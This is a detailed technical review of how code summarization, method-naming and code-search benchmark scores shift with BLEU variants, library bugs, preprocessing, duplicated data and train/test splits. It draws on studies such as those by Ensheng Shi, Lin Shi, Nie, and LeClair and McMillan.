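Papineni and colleagues did not need smoothing because they computed BLEU for a whole test set at once. This corpus-level BLEU adds up the matching sequences and the total sequences across all summaries before computing the four precisions. Sentence-level BLEU scores each summary separately and averages the results. If the test set consists of the example above and one eight-word summary that matches its reference exactly, unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU gives (0 + 100) / 2, or 50. Corpus-level BLEU gives 72.3 for the same two summaries,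 because the longer one contributes more sequences.

### Six versions of BLEU on the same summaries

The table shows the scores that Ensheng Shi and colleagues calculated with six versions of BLEU for each model's summaries on the original TL-CodeSum test set. Gros and colleagues named most of these versions after the papers or datasets that had used them.

| Version | Level | Treatment of zeros | CodeNN | Deepcom | Astattgru | Rencos | NCS |
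|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | Sentence | No smoothing, old software | 51.98 | 40.18 | 50.87 | 58.64 | 57.08 |
| BLEU-DC | Sentence | Value depends on summary length | 36.50 | 24.46 | 35.77 | 47.78 | 45.97 |
| BLEU-NCS | Sentence | Add 1 to all counts | 33.78 | 22.26 | 32.64 | 47.17 | 45.51 |
| BLEU-CN | Sentence | Add 1 for two or more words | 33.07 | 21.18 | 31.98 | 46.75 | 45.19 |
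| BLEU-RC | Sentence | Add a tiny constant | 26.32 | 13.74 | 25.87 | 40.39 | 38.37 |
| BLEU-FC | Corpus | No smoothing | 26.04 | 12.14 | 27.11 | 41.01 | 36.89 |

Deepcom's BLEU score for the same output ranges from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the version of the metric. A reader who compared its BLEU-DM score from one paper with NCS's BLEU-FC score from another would conclude that Deepcom was better, although NCS scores at least 16 points higher than Deepcom on every version.

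The models rank the same in every row, except that CodeNN and Astattgru swap places on BLEU-FC. The choice of version therefore had little effect on comparisons that treated every model the same way. The weaker models' scores vary more, because their summaries more often lack a matching four-word sequence, and the score then depends on how the software handles the resulting zero.

Gros and colleagues ran a similar test on 5,000 pairs of comments. Each pair came from two different methods in the same Java class, with one comment serving as the "summary" and the other as the reference. Scores from seven BLEU implementations ranged from 21.2 to 24.8, a spread larger than many of the gains that papers had claimed. A comment on the wrong method thus scored about 22, close to the best published results on some datasets.

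BLEU scores also depend on how the software divides text into tokens. In an example from the same paper, the reference is "calls function foo()" and the summary is "uses function foo()". If "foo()" is one token, each text has three tokens and the longest match is two tokens. If the brackets are separate tokens, each text has five tokens and the longest match is four. Separating the brackets raises the score by more than 15 points with one kind of smoothing and by nearly 40 with another.

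Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one translation system under several common tokenization schemes and found differences of up to 1.8 points. To address this, Post wrote sacreBLEU, a program that does its own processing of the reference text and prints a short string listing its settings.

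Ensheng Shi and colleagues tested which version best matches human judgment by having five annotators rate 300 generated summaries from 0 to 4 for how close they were in meaning to the original comment. BLEU-DC agreed best with the ratings. Its rank correlation with them (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.54 for single summaries and about 0.65 for groups of 20 or more, compared with 0.32 and about 0.4 for corpus-level BLEU-FC. The annotators did not judge whether the summaries described the code correctly, so the test does not show how well BLEU works for summaries that improve on the original comment.

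Small differences in BLEU scores mean little, whichever version is used. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) summarizes a study in which Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between summarization models less than 1.5 points apart. They also found that differences of less than two points did not reliably predict human preference.

### Bugs in a scoring library

Three of the six versions use NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Ensheng Shi and colleagues found that its BLEU functions changed between releases and that several releases contained errors.

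In NLTK 3.2, the function for unsmoothed BLEU skipped any precision that was zero and averaged the others, which greatly inflated the scores of poor summaries. Method 4, the smoothing function behind BLEU-DC, replaced zeros with values that were too large in releases up to 3.4. In release 3.5, the replacement values could exceed 100 percent, the maximum for a precision, and sometimes exceeded 700 percent. The team reported the error and supplied a correction, which went into release 3.6.

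The table applies these rules to the example about the current user and gives the team's scores for CodeNN on TL-CodeSum.

| Function and NLTK release | Example summary | CodeNN |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing, 3.2 | 42.2 | 51.98 |
| No smoothing, 3.3 and later | 0 | 26.32 |
| Method 4, 3.2 to 3.4 | 30.2 | 36.50 |
| Method 4, 3.5 | 62.7 | 42.39 |
| Method 4, 3.6 | 25.2 | 28.35 |

In release 3.5, the example's four-word precision is 305 percent, although its true value is 0. A score can therefore halve when someone updates the library and reruns an old scoring script on the same summaries.

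The bugs also account for much of the spread in the previous table. Deepcom's score of 40.18 comes from the faulty unsmoothed function. Without the two versions that the bugs affected, its scores range from 12.14 to 22.26. This remaining difference, still nearly a factor of two, comes from legitimate choices of level and smoothing.

### Scores copied from other papers

Some teams copied the scores of older models from earlier papers. Ahmad and colleagues took all of their baseline scores from a 2019 paper by Wei and colleagues. According to Ensheng Shi and colleagues, the published code of the two papers uses different versions of BLEU, BLEU-DC in Wei's and BLEU-NCS in Ahmad's. In 2021, Wu and colleagues copied scores from Ahmad's paper into their own and did not publish their code.

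Ensheng Shi's team warns that such papers may overestimate their own models. Ahmad and colleagues, however, probably scored their model more strictly than its competitors, because BLEU-NCS is 0.5 to 3.1 points lower than BLEU-DC for every model in the team's table of six BLEU versions.

However, their model had an advantage in preprocessing. On TL-CodeSum, their plain Transformer scored 43.41, against 42.39 for the best copied baseline, a lead of 1.02. They had split compound names in the code into separate words, which Wei's team had not done. They report that the plain model scored 0.60 lower without this step, so more than half of its lead came from preprocessing. Their full model, with further improvements, scored 44.58.

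The copied scores also disagree with the later measurements on which older model is better. Deepcom scores 39.75 to CodeNN's 27.60 in Wei's results, but 24.46 to CodeNN's 36.50 in Ensheng Shi's, on the same dataset and with the same version of BLEU. Deepcom's code was not public, so Shi's team reimplemented it, reproduced the scores in the original Deepcom paper and checked with Deepcom's developers. Because BLEU cannot explain the reversal, the possible causes are preprocessing, training settings and differences between implementations.

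### Four preprocessing operations and their 16 combinations

Ensheng Shi and colleagues surveyed summarization papers since 2010 and picked the four most common operations on the input code:

- replacing strings and numbers with generic symbols
- splitting identifiers into words
- removing punctuation
- putting everything in lower case

Each of the four preprocessing operations can be used or skipped, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The researchers trained CodeNN, Astattgru, Rencos and NCS on each combination and scored them with the corrected BLEU-DC on a version of TL-CodeSum without duplicates across its data splits. They left out Deepcom because it does not read the source text directly.

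They summarize the effect as a range from −18 to +25 percent, but the low end is measured against a model's best result and the high end against another model's worst. Without any preprocessing, NCS scores 18 percent lower (11.22) than with its best combination of operations (13.67). With every operation except punctuation removal, Astattgru scores 25 percent higher (6.62) than with its worst combination (5.30). The table gives the scores needed for a consistent comparison.

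| Model | No preprocessing | Worst combination | Best combination | Gain from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 7.06 | 6.98 | 7.54 | 8% |
| Astattgru | 5.67 | 5.30 | 6.67 | 26% |
| Rencos | 20.21 | 20.21 | 24.21 | 20% |
| NCS | 11.22 | 11.12 | 13.67 | 23% |

Compared with no preprocessing, combinations of preprocessing steps change scores by −7 percent (the worst for Astattgru) to +22 percent (the best for NCS). Preprocessing can raise scores considerably and rarely lowers them much.

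Only splitting identifiers had a statistically significant effect. Averaged over the four models, it raised the score from 11.34 to 12.15, though CodeNN gained almost nothing. Splitting probably helps because a name like `getHostName` can be missing from the training data even when its three parts appear there many times. Lowercasing raised the score from 11.56 to 11.92, which could be chance, and the other two operations changed it by less than 0.1.

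The four models ranked in the same order under all 16 combinations. The gaps between them were so large that CodeNN with its worst preprocessing still beat Astattgru with its best. New models seldom beat their predecessors by that much. Ahmad's plain Transformer, for example, led by 1.02 points, and preprocessing can change a score by considerably more than that.

### TL-CodeSum without the copies

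Ensheng Shi's team found that about 20 percent of TL-CodeSum consists of exact copies. They removed the duplicated examples from the test set, reducing it from 8,714 methods to 6,449, and left the training set unchanged.

Every score fell sharply. BLEU-CN is a plain average over all summaries, so the scores on the two test sets also give the average on the 2,265 methods that the team removed. For CodeNN, that average is (8,714 × 33.07 − 6,449 × 15.64) / 2,265 = 82.7.

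| Model | Original test set | Copies removed | Removed methods only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 33.07 | 15.64 | 82.7 |
| Deepcom | 21.18 | 11.26 | 49.4 |
| Astattgru | 31.98 | 13.35 | 85.0 |
| Rencos | 46.75 | 29.81 | 95.0 |
| NCS | 45.19 | 27.99 | 94.2 |

Four of the five models reproduced the comments on the copied methods almost word for word. The drop is far larger than the one Allamanis measured for documentation, partly because a bigger share of the TL-CodeSum test set had copies in the training set.

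With so many copies, a model can score well without writing anything new. Gros and colleagues used an ordinary search engine to find the training method most similar to each test method and returned its comment as the summary. On the data from Ahmad's repository, this scored 45.6, against 44.6 for Ahmad's Transformer on the same version of BLEU. Gros and colleagues call this dataset DeepCom, while Ahmad and colleagues credit it to the paper that introduced TL-CodeSum. On CodeNN's dataset, which comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and contains few copies, the search engine scored 7.6 and the CodeNN model 20.4.

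Ensheng Shi and colleagues then added random training examples to the clean test set in different proportions and tested the same five models on each mixture. All the scores rose with the share of these copies. Rencos gained the most, because its search step finds the identical method in the training set. The ranking also changed, as CodeNN beat Astattgru only on the test set without copies.

The team recommends testing without copies to see how well a model generalizes, and also reporting results at several duplication ratios.

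### Twelve kinds of noise

Copies are only one of the problems in these datasets. Lin Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, had nine people sort 1,600 pairs of code and comments from four datasets. They used TL-CodeSum, Funcom, the Java part of CodeSearchNet and PCSD, a set of about 105,000 Python functions. The sorting produced twelve kinds of noise, seven in the comments and five in the code:

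- **Comments:** sentences cut off too early, sentences that run on too long, leftover web markup and links, names wrongly split into words, fragments of text in other languages, questions, and notes about unfinished work
- **Code:** empty methods, methods that a programmer had disabled by turning them into comments, comments inside the code, generated code such as simple getters and setters, and duplicates

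The team then wrote a rule-based cleaning tool called CAT, which repairs some of these pairs and deletes others. It detected each kind of noise with an F1 of at least 93 percent on examples they had not used to write the rules.

CAT flagged 31.2 percent of the pairs in PCSD, 37.2 percent in CodeSearchNet, 41.9 percent in TL-CodeSum and 65.8 percent in Funcom. The most common problem in CodeSearchNet was leftover markup and links (24.4 percent of pairs). In TL-CodeSum, the main problems were overlong sentences (22.8 percent) and copies (18.4 percent). In Funcom, they were generated code (29.8 percent), which the dataset's makers had tried to remove, and split names in the comments (24.1 percent).

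Some of these categories are debatable. A getter with a correct one-line comment is a valid but easy example, and LeClair's team may have split the names on purpose. The percentages depend on what the researchers wanted a summarization model to learn.

To measure the effect on scores, Lin Shi's team trained each of three models (NCS, Rencos and NNGen) on the original training set, on the cleaned set, and on a random sample of the original the same size as the cleaned set. NNGen returns the comment of the most similar training example. The table shows BLEU-4 after training on the original and on the cleaned data.

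| Dataset | NNGen | NCS | Rencos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | 10.05 → 11.20 | 6.42 → 7.64 | 6.43 → 7.44 |
| TL-CodeSum | 20.74 → 35.19 | 27.09 → 31.38 | 29.19 → 37.00 |
| CodeSearchNet (Java) | 3.42 → 4.96 | 3.02 → 3.87 | 2.64 → 4.56 |
| PCSD | 10.45 → 14.00 | 11.36 → 16.48 | 12.93 → 16.10 |

The team reports average gains of 27 percent for NNGen, 21 percent for NCS and 24 percent for Rencos, but it divided each gain by the new score. The usual method, which the team used for its other metrics, is to divide by the old score, and this gives averages of 40, 27 and 35 percent. The percentages look large partly because the scores are low. Six of the twelve gains, all those on Funcom and CodeSearchNet, are smaller than the two points that Roy's team considers meaningful.

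The gains do not come from the smaller size of the cleaned sets, since training on a random sample of the original data usually lowered the score. The one exception is NNGen on TL-CodeSum, which improved from 20.74 to 27.51 when it searched a random sample of the original data instead of all of it. This improvement, which the paper does not explain, casts some doubt on the largest gain in the table.

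The team tested every model on cleaned test sets, whatever data it was trained on. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of the training data, but it does not show how much a score changes when only the test set is cleaned, so nobody can convert an old score into a new one. Cleaning the test set could lower a score, because deleting getters and copies removes easy examples, or raise it, because removing stray markup from the references makes them easier to match.

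The cleaned and deduplicated versions of the TL-CodeSum test set also differ. CAT left 7,584 test methods, 1,135 more than remained after Ensheng Shi's team removed the copies. The cleaned set must therefore include at least 1,135 methods that that team removed, perhaps because CAT deleted the matching training examples instead. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (Kang Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a fourth version, which comes from Lin Shi's release but has only 4,985 test methods.

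NCS has been tested on all four versions:

| Source | Training data | Test methods | Metric | NCS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Original | 8,714 | BLEU-NCS | 44.58 |
| Ensheng Shi and colleagues | Original | 8,714 | BLEU-NCS | 45.51 |
| Ensheng Shi and colleagues | Original | 6,449 | BLEU-NCS | 28.42 |
| Lin Shi and colleagues | Original | 7,584 | BLEU-4 | 27.09 |
| Lin Shi and colleagues | Cleaned | 7,584 | BLEU-4 | 31.38 |
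| Kang Yang and colleagues | Cleaned | 4,985 | "Standard" BLEU | 21.55 |

The first two rows agree to within a point, so a second team can reproduce a score if it uses the same data and metric. A new model that scored 30 on TL-CodeSum could look much worse or much better than NCS, depending on which row it was compared with.

### Rebuilt comments and newer metrics

Tests of large language models have since shown a deeper problem with scoring summaries against old comments: the scores can rank models in the opposite order from human raters. Kang Yang and colleagues compared summaries by six large models with those of three small models trained on TL-CodeSum, including NCS. The small models scored 21.55 to 22.54 BLEU and the large ones 11.24 to 17.49. But when people rated summaries of 357 sampled methods from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them, the small models averaged 3.29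 to 3.36, the programmers' own comments 3.48 and the large models 3.58 to 4.03, with the highest rating going to GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest BLEU score.

The small models learn the style of the dataset's comments, which raises their BLEU scores. A large model that describes the method in different words scores lower, even if its description is better than the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also criticizes reference comments, which may be poor and may share few words with a good summary.

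Kang Yang's team then rebuilt CodeSearchNet. They had GPT-3.5 write new comments for about 2.07 million functions, at a cost of roughly $2,000, and pre-trained the code model CodeT5 again on the new data. They then fine-tuned it for summarization and scored it on USE, which compares the meaning of two texts using numerical representations. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's comments instead of the human ones raised the original CodeT5's score from 0.594 to 0.778. The references for this test were also GPT-3.5's comments, so part of the gain reflects a match in style. Pre-training on the new comments raised the score only from 0.594 to 0.600 when the fine-tuning data stayed human. Because a language model wrote the reference answers in this version of CodeSearchNet, scores on it cannot be compared with older ones.

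Researchers have not settled on a replacement for BLEU. *TREAT* (2025), a test suite for code models, uses GPT-4o to rate summaries of 200 functions on a scale of 1 to 5. Such ratings depend on the judging model and its instructions, just as BLEU scores depend on the smoothing method. *Precision in Practice* (2026) still reports BLEU-4, computed with the Rencos team's code, and adds ratings by a language model for open-source projects, where the quality of the reference comments varies.

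The old datasets also remain in use. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of work on prompting language models for summaries, found that about 55 percent of the studies it covered relied on large benchmarks such as CodeSearchNet, CodeXGLUE and TL-CodeSum, with a wide variety of metrics. *SONAR* (2026) proposes a metric that needs no reference comment, but it has to run the code to check whether a summary is correct, and almost every widely used summarization dataset contains code that cannot run.

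## Code summarization and method naming: random, project and time splits

Programmers on the same project reuse its vocabulary, its stock comment phrases and often whole method names. A model trained on part of a project can therefore do well on the rest without learning much that helps with other code. Nie and colleagues listed 18 papers from 2016 to 2021 that introduced models for comment generation or method naming. Fifteen used a random split and four used a cross-project split, with one paper using both. None trained on older code and tested on newer code.

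Readers can't tell from a dataset's name how a paper split it. *Keywords Guided Method Name Generation* (2021) notes that some papers split Java-small, a set of 11 Java projects, by project and others by file. The term "cross-project" can also mislead. In *code2vec* (2018), Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues use it to describe a training corpus drawn from many projects. They shuffled the files of all 10,072 projects together before dividing them, so Nie and colleagues count the paper as using a random split.

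### Splitting Funcom by project and by function

LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, tested the effect on Funcom, the set of 2.1 million Java methods from the previous section. They trained the same standard neural translation model, attendgru, on data split by project and on data split randomly by function. They made four splits of each kind because the result of a single split could be due to chance. The table gives the BLEU scores.

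| Split | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By project | 17.81 | 16.73 | 17.11 | 17.99 | 17.41 |
| By function | 20.97 | 23.74 | 23.67 | 23.68 | 23.02 |

The random split raised the average score by nearly a third. LeClair and McMillan call the increase "false" because it depends on having functions from the test projects in the training set. For example, a random split can put one version of an overloaded method in the training set and another, with the same name but different parameters, in the test set.

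Scores on the four project splits also differ by up to 1.26 points, with the same model and the same source data. Two teams that each draw their own project split of Funcom could therefore report scores a point apart for the same model. When automatically generated code was left in the data, scores varied even more, from 15.66 to 19.11.

Splitting by project does not remove code that programmers copy from one project to another. Bansal, Haque and McMillan (2021), in *Project-Level Encoding for Neural Source Code Summarization of Subroutines*, kept Funcom's project split but applied a stricter filter for copied code. They had to rerun all the older models, and most scored lower than in their original papers.

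When LeClair and McMillan changed the split, they also changed the test set, so some of the difference in scores could come from easier test examples. That part is probably small, since each test set has about 100,000 methods, but their design cannot separate it from the effect of the training data.

### Scoring two splits on the same examples

Nie and colleagues solved this problem with a common test set. They needed to know when each method was written, which existing datasets did not record, so they collected 77,475 commented Java methods from 160 large GitHub projects. For each project, they compared the code as it stood at the start of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They then built the splits in six steps:

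1. They sorted each project's methods by period: before 2019, during 2019 and during 2020.
2. Within each project and period, they randomly marked 70 percent of the methods for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.
3. They randomly divided the projects themselves in the same proportions.
4. They built three versions of the dataset. The random split follows the marks from step 2, and the cross-project split follows the division of projects in step 3. The time-based split trains on methods from before 2019, validates on those from 2019 and tests on those from 2020.
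5. For each pair of splits, they took the methods that are test examples under both. These form the common test set for the pair.
6. They cut all the training sets to the same size, 50,879 methods, and removed test examples with exact copies in the training or validation data.

Suppose a hypothetical method, `parseHeader`, was written in 2017, step 2 marks it for testing, and step 3 puts its project in the test group. It is then in the common test set of the random and cross-project splits. The random split's training set includes other methods from the same project, but the cross-project split's training set includes none. Models trained on the two splits have the same amount of training data and are tested on the same method, so a difference in their results cannot come from the difficulty of the test. Under the time-based split, `parseHeader` is a training example, so Nie and colleagues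 could not use it to compare that split with another.

For comment generation, each pair of splits has its own common test set, with 3,362 methods for the random and cross-project splits, 2,013 for the random and time-based splits, and 2,220 for the cross-project and time-based splits. A test set shared by all three splits would have contained less than 4 percent of the data. Scores are comparable within a pair but not between pairs.

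### Comment generation on the common test sets

Nie and colleagues trained three models to write comments. The Transformer (called NCS in the previous section) and the simpler Seq2Seq model both come from Ahmad and colleagues. The third, DeepComHybrid, is a later version of Deepcom that reads a method's tokens as well as its syntax tree. Each table cell gives two BLEU scores on the same test methods, one for each split named at the top, in that order.

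| Model | Random / cross-project | Random / time-based | Cross-project / time-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepComHybrid | 45.0 / 11.4 | 52.6 / 43.2 | 11.0 / 45.6 |
| Seq2Seq | 53.8 / 13.7 | 61.7 / 53.2 | 13.4 / 53.3 |
| Transformer | 58.1 / 14.1 | 65.6 / 56.3 | 14.3 / 56.1 |

The Transformer scores 58.1 when it has trained on other methods from the test projects and 14.1 when it has not. Its score on the time-based split is only about nine points lower than on the random split.

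The three models keep the same order throughout, but the gaps between them change. The Transformer leads Seq2Seq by 4.3 points with the random split, but by only 0.4 points on the same methods with the cross-project split, a lead that is not statistically significant.

Much of the drop comes from repeated comments. Nie and colleagues removed exact copies, but 56.3 percent of the methods in the common test sets still had a comment that appeared word for word in the training data. Without those methods, the Transformer scores 32.9 with the random split and 12.6 with the cross-project split. A stricter filter, which removes test methods more than 90 percent similar to a training example in both code and comment, gives 26.8 and 13.1. The gap between the two splits narrows from 44 points to 20 and then to 14.

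Some of these near-copies may be older versions of the same method. When a method's code changed between two of the yearly snapshots, Nie and colleagues treated the new version as a separate example, so an edited method could be in the test set while its earlier version was in the training set, even with a time-based split.

### Why code2vec and code2seq change places

The ranking reverses in method naming, where a model predicts a method's hidden name from the rest of its code. Nie and colleagues compared code2vec with its successor, code2seq. The table gives F1 in the same format as before.

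| Model | Random / cross-project | Random / time-based | Cross-project / time-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 57.9 / 16.7 | 63.7 / 56.2 | 13.0 / 53.9 |
| code2seq | 46.5 / 33.0 | 46.9 / 42.9 | 28.8 / 40.6 |

Code2vec leads by 11.4 points with the random split and by 13.3 with the time-based split. With the cross-project split, code2seq scores about twice as high as code2vec.

This happens because the two models produce names differently. Both read a method as a collection of paths through its syntax tree, each connecting two tokens in the code. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021), code2vec combines the paths into one vector and compares it with a stored vector for every method name it learned in training. It then picks the most probable of those names, so it can never propose a name that was missing from the training data. Code2seq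 writes the name one part at a time. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of `setMaxConnectionsPerServer`, which the model treats as "set max connections per server". Code2seq can therefore combine familiar parts into a name that never appeared in the training data.

code2vec chooses from the names in its training set, which works well when the right name is among them. Methods in one project often share names, so a random split puts many of the right names in the training set. With a cross-project split, the training names come from other projects, and the best available name is often a poor match. A poor match can still get partial credit, because F1 counts the parts of a name separately and ignores their order. If the right name is `countLines`, the answer `linesCount` counts as fully correct, and `count` gets full precision but a recall of only one half.

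The code2vec model can only predict method names that occur whole in its training data. The code2vec paper argues that this matters little, because only 13 percent of its test examples had names outside the training data, and those names would be nearly impossible to predict anyway. But that figure depends on the paper's split, which shuffled files from all projects together and had 14 million training methods.

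Nie and colleagues also removed test methods whose names appear in the training data, which was 72.5 percent of them. Code2seq then scores higher under every split:

| Model | Random / cross-project | Random / time-based |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 28.1 / 12.9 | 26.5 / 14.3 |
| code2seq | 39.9 / 31.9 | 33.3 / 30.3 |

The reversal also disappears under the stricter similarity filter. Nie and colleagues write that their findings hold after filtering, but the reversal remains only under the mildest filter, which removes test methods whose code is identical to that of a training example. Code2vec's advantage therefore comes from names it has already seen. Whether that advantage matters depends on the use, since a programmer may want a tool that repeats the names in her project.

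The original comparison of the two models doesn't show the reversal either. Alon, Levy and colleagues tested both on code2vec's data, split by file, and on a new dataset, Java-large, split by project.

| Model | code2vec's data, split by file | Java-large, split by project |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 58.4 | 42.7 |
| code2seq | 66.6 | 59.2 |

Code2seq leads on both splits, and its lead doubles on the project split. The difference from Nie's result may come from the amount of data, since these models trained on about 14 to 15 million methods instead of 50,879. The kind of random split may also matter, because splitting by file keeps all the methods of a file together, whereas Nie and colleagues shuffled individual methods. The random split favours code2vec in both studies, but it puts code2vec ahead of code2seq only in Nie's.

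### The "basically unchanged" rankings

Ensheng Shi and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from the five summarization models described in the previous section. They split Funcom by project and by method, and the Java part of CodeSearchNet by project, by class and by method. A class split keeps each class's methods together but can put classes from the same project in different sets. The scores are BLEU averages over three training runs.

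| Model | Funcom, project | Funcom, method | CodeSearchNet, project | CodeSearchNet, class | CodeSearchNet, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 12.64 | 18.68 | 3.32 | 9.57 | 12.71 |
| Deepcom | 9.12 | 11.65 | 1.98 | 6.14 | 7.85 |
| Astattgru | 15.58 | 21.73 | 6.86 | 11.72 | 15.83 |
| Rencos | 15.47 | 23.81 | 6.65 | 14.37 | 19.56 |
| NCS | 18.07 | 29.03 | 6.66 | 17.96 | 25.17 |

Every model does better when methods from one project can appear in both the training and test sets. NCS scores nearly four times as high on CodeSearchNet when it is split by method as when it is split by project. One cause is that, for all models except Deepcom, the share of words outside the vocabulary rises from 34 percent with the method split to 49 percent with the project split.

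The team describes the rankings as "basically unchanged" and concludes that one way of splitting is enough if time or data is limited. Its own table supports that conclusion less than the wording suggests. On Funcom split by project, Astattgru and Rencos are tied, since Astattgru's lead of 0.11 is no more than the standard deviation of its own three runs. When Funcom is split by method, Rencos is clearly ahead, by 2.08.

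The change is larger on CodeSearchNet. With the method split, NCS leads Rencos by 5.6 points and Astattgru by 9.3. With the project split, all three score between 6.65 and 6.86, and Astattgru's score varies by about three points from run to run. Another table in the same paper gives Astattgru 5.01 on what appears to be the same data, with the other four scores unchanged. In both tables, NCS has no measurable lead over Rencos with the project split.

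The run-to-run variation doesn't include the effect of how the projects are divided. Ensheng Shi and colleagues trained each model three times on a single division, whereas LeClair and McMillan found that scores differed by more than a point between divisions. Some of that difference affects all models alike, but a lead of 0.11 on one division is still no evidence that a model is better.

The two studies' results on comment generation agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nie's three models also kept their order, and the two closest, Transformer and Seq2Seq, became hard to tell apart across projects. The ranking reversed outright in method naming, which Ensheng Shi's team did not test.

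The choice of models explains part of the difference. All five of Shi's models write a summary word by word, so unlike code2vec, they aren't limited to complete answers from the training set. Rencos comes closest to code2vec in this respect, because it looks up similar training methods while it writes. On Funcom, its score rises by 54 percent when the split changes from project to method, compared with 39 percent for Astattgru, which has no search step. As a result, Rencos, which ties with Astattgru on the project split, leads on the method split. The search step cannot be the only cause of such gains, since NCS gains 61 percent without one.

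Deepcom is last and CodeNN fourth in every column, usually by a wide margin, so changing the split is unlikely to change their ranks. Using one split is therefore reasonable for showing that an old model is far behind. But the gap between a new model and its strongest predecessor is often a point or two, so a single split can mislead.

The drop in score from changing the split also varies between datasets. When NCS, the Transformer from Ahmad and colleagues, moves from a random to a cross-project split, its score falls by 38 percent on Funcom, 74 percent on CodeSearchNet and 76 percent on Nie's data. Readers therefore cannot convert a random-split score into a cross-project score by subtracting a fixed percentage.

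### Which split resembles everyday use

Nie and colleagues argue that a paper should state a model's intended use before choosing the split. The random split is meant for a project where some comments are already written, but it matches that use only loosely. It lets a model train on 2020 code from project A and be tested on 2018 code from project B, while also training on 2020 code from B and being tested on 2018 code from A. A programmer writing the 2018 code would not have both sets of examples.

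The cross-project split represents using a model on a project that has no comments. Few projects stay that way, and once the programmer has accepted some generated comments, she can use them to train the next model. Nie and colleagues consider the time-based split's use case the most realistic, in which the programmer takes a model trained on everything written so far, including her own project, and applies it to new methods.

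On the 2,220 methods that the cross-project and time-based test sets share, the Transformer scores 14.3 after cross-project training and 56.1 after training on older code. Every model scores higher after training on older code, on every metric. Nie and colleagues therefore think cross-project scores may understate how useful a model is in daily work.

Their argument depends on repeated comments, though. After they removed test methods whose comments already appear in the training data, the same two scores were 11.6 and 17.8. The model trained on older code still scores higher, but most of the original gap came from comments that the model could repeat. A programmer may like having a project's standard phrases filled in, but the score is a weaker measure of how well the model explains unfamiliar code.

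The relevant test also depends on whether the tool can learn from the user's project. Retraining a model on a company's own code is close to the time-based test. Using a ready-made model on private code is closer to the cross-project test, because the model has never seen the project.

LeClair and McMillan had already allowed for the first case. They generally recommend splitting by project, but for a tool built into a programming editor they accept training on older code from the same project. If a programmer asks for a comment at revision 75 of a project that later reaches revision 100, the model may train only on revisions 1 to 74. They did not run this experiment.

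Nie and colleagues suggest two further designs. The first combines the cross-project and time-based splits, so a model trains only on older code from other projects. This is a stricter test of unseen code but, in their view, less like normal use. The second keeps training the same model as new code arrives. They add that any pre-training data must also be older than the test data.

### Newer models and other tasks

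*Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (Zhao and Fard, 2024) appears to be the closest later test of both tasks. It tests pre-trained models on R, a language for statistics. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 generally did better when trained on the project they were tested on. In method naming across projects, CodeT5 had the highest accuracy, 0.20, followed by UniXcoder at 0.19.

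*Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) tested tools that decide whether a method's name fits its body, both within and across projects. For the within-project tests, it took the precaution that LeClair and McMillan recommended. The training data contained only code older than the test code, and none of the test methods.

Security tools also do worse across projects. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), UniXcoder's F1 for finding vulnerable Java code falls from 0.446 to 0.298 when the training and test data come from different projects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) reports drops of 16 to 28 percent. Time-based splits are also complicated by changes in the mix of vulnerabilities over the years. In the data used for *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), one common type of memory error makes up less than 7 percent of the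 training examples and more than 16 percent of the test examples.

Splitting a benchmark by project does not keep a test project out of the pre-training data of today's large language models, but the user can still choose which code goes into the prompt. *CL4SE* (2026), a benchmark of such prompting, gave each model examples from the same repository as the function it had to summarize. Every model did best with one example, and scores fell steadily as the number rose from two to five. Because these scores depend on how many examples the prompt contains and which project they come from, papers need to report both, just as they need to report the split for a model they train themselves.

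## CodeSearchNet search: query filters and the number of candidates

Some published CodeSearchNet search scores were measured with 1,000 candidate functions and others with up to 52,660, and at least one leaderboard lists both kinds in the same column.

### The original test with 1,000 candidates

Husain and colleagues use each function's documentation as the query and rank the function among 1,000 candidates. They warned that documentation differs from a real query. Programmers often write a function and its documentation at the same time, so the two tend to share vocabulary, and some comments are out of date or not in English.

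Feng and colleagues kept the 999 distractors when they tested CodeBERT, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the six programming languages. To rate a candidate, they joined the query and the function into one input and had the model classify the pair as a match or not.

### What GraphCodeBERT's team changed

Guo and colleagues noticed that some queries contained material unrelated to the code, such as links to other websites. They removed four kinds of example:

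- functions that a parser could not turn into a syntax tree
- queries with fewer than 3 or more than 256 tokens
- queries containing special tokens such as "http://"
- queries that were empty or not in English

Their version has 52,561 test queries, about half of the 100,529 test examples in the Hugging Face release. The training set also shrank by about half, to 908,224 examples.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) used different filters in *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search*. They examined 394,471 comments from the Java part of CodeSearchNet and found that more than a third had features that real queries hardly ever have. These features included links and foreign-language text, along with two that Guo's list does not mention, web markup and Javadoc tags. They also filtered by meaning, because some comments are correct English sentences that nobody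 would type into a search engine, such as a warning that a property requires Java 6. For this step, they trained a model on Stack Overflow question titles and dropped the comments that least resembled them. Training an older search model, DeepCS, on the cleaned data raised its MRR by an average of 19.2 percent over three hand-labelled test sets.

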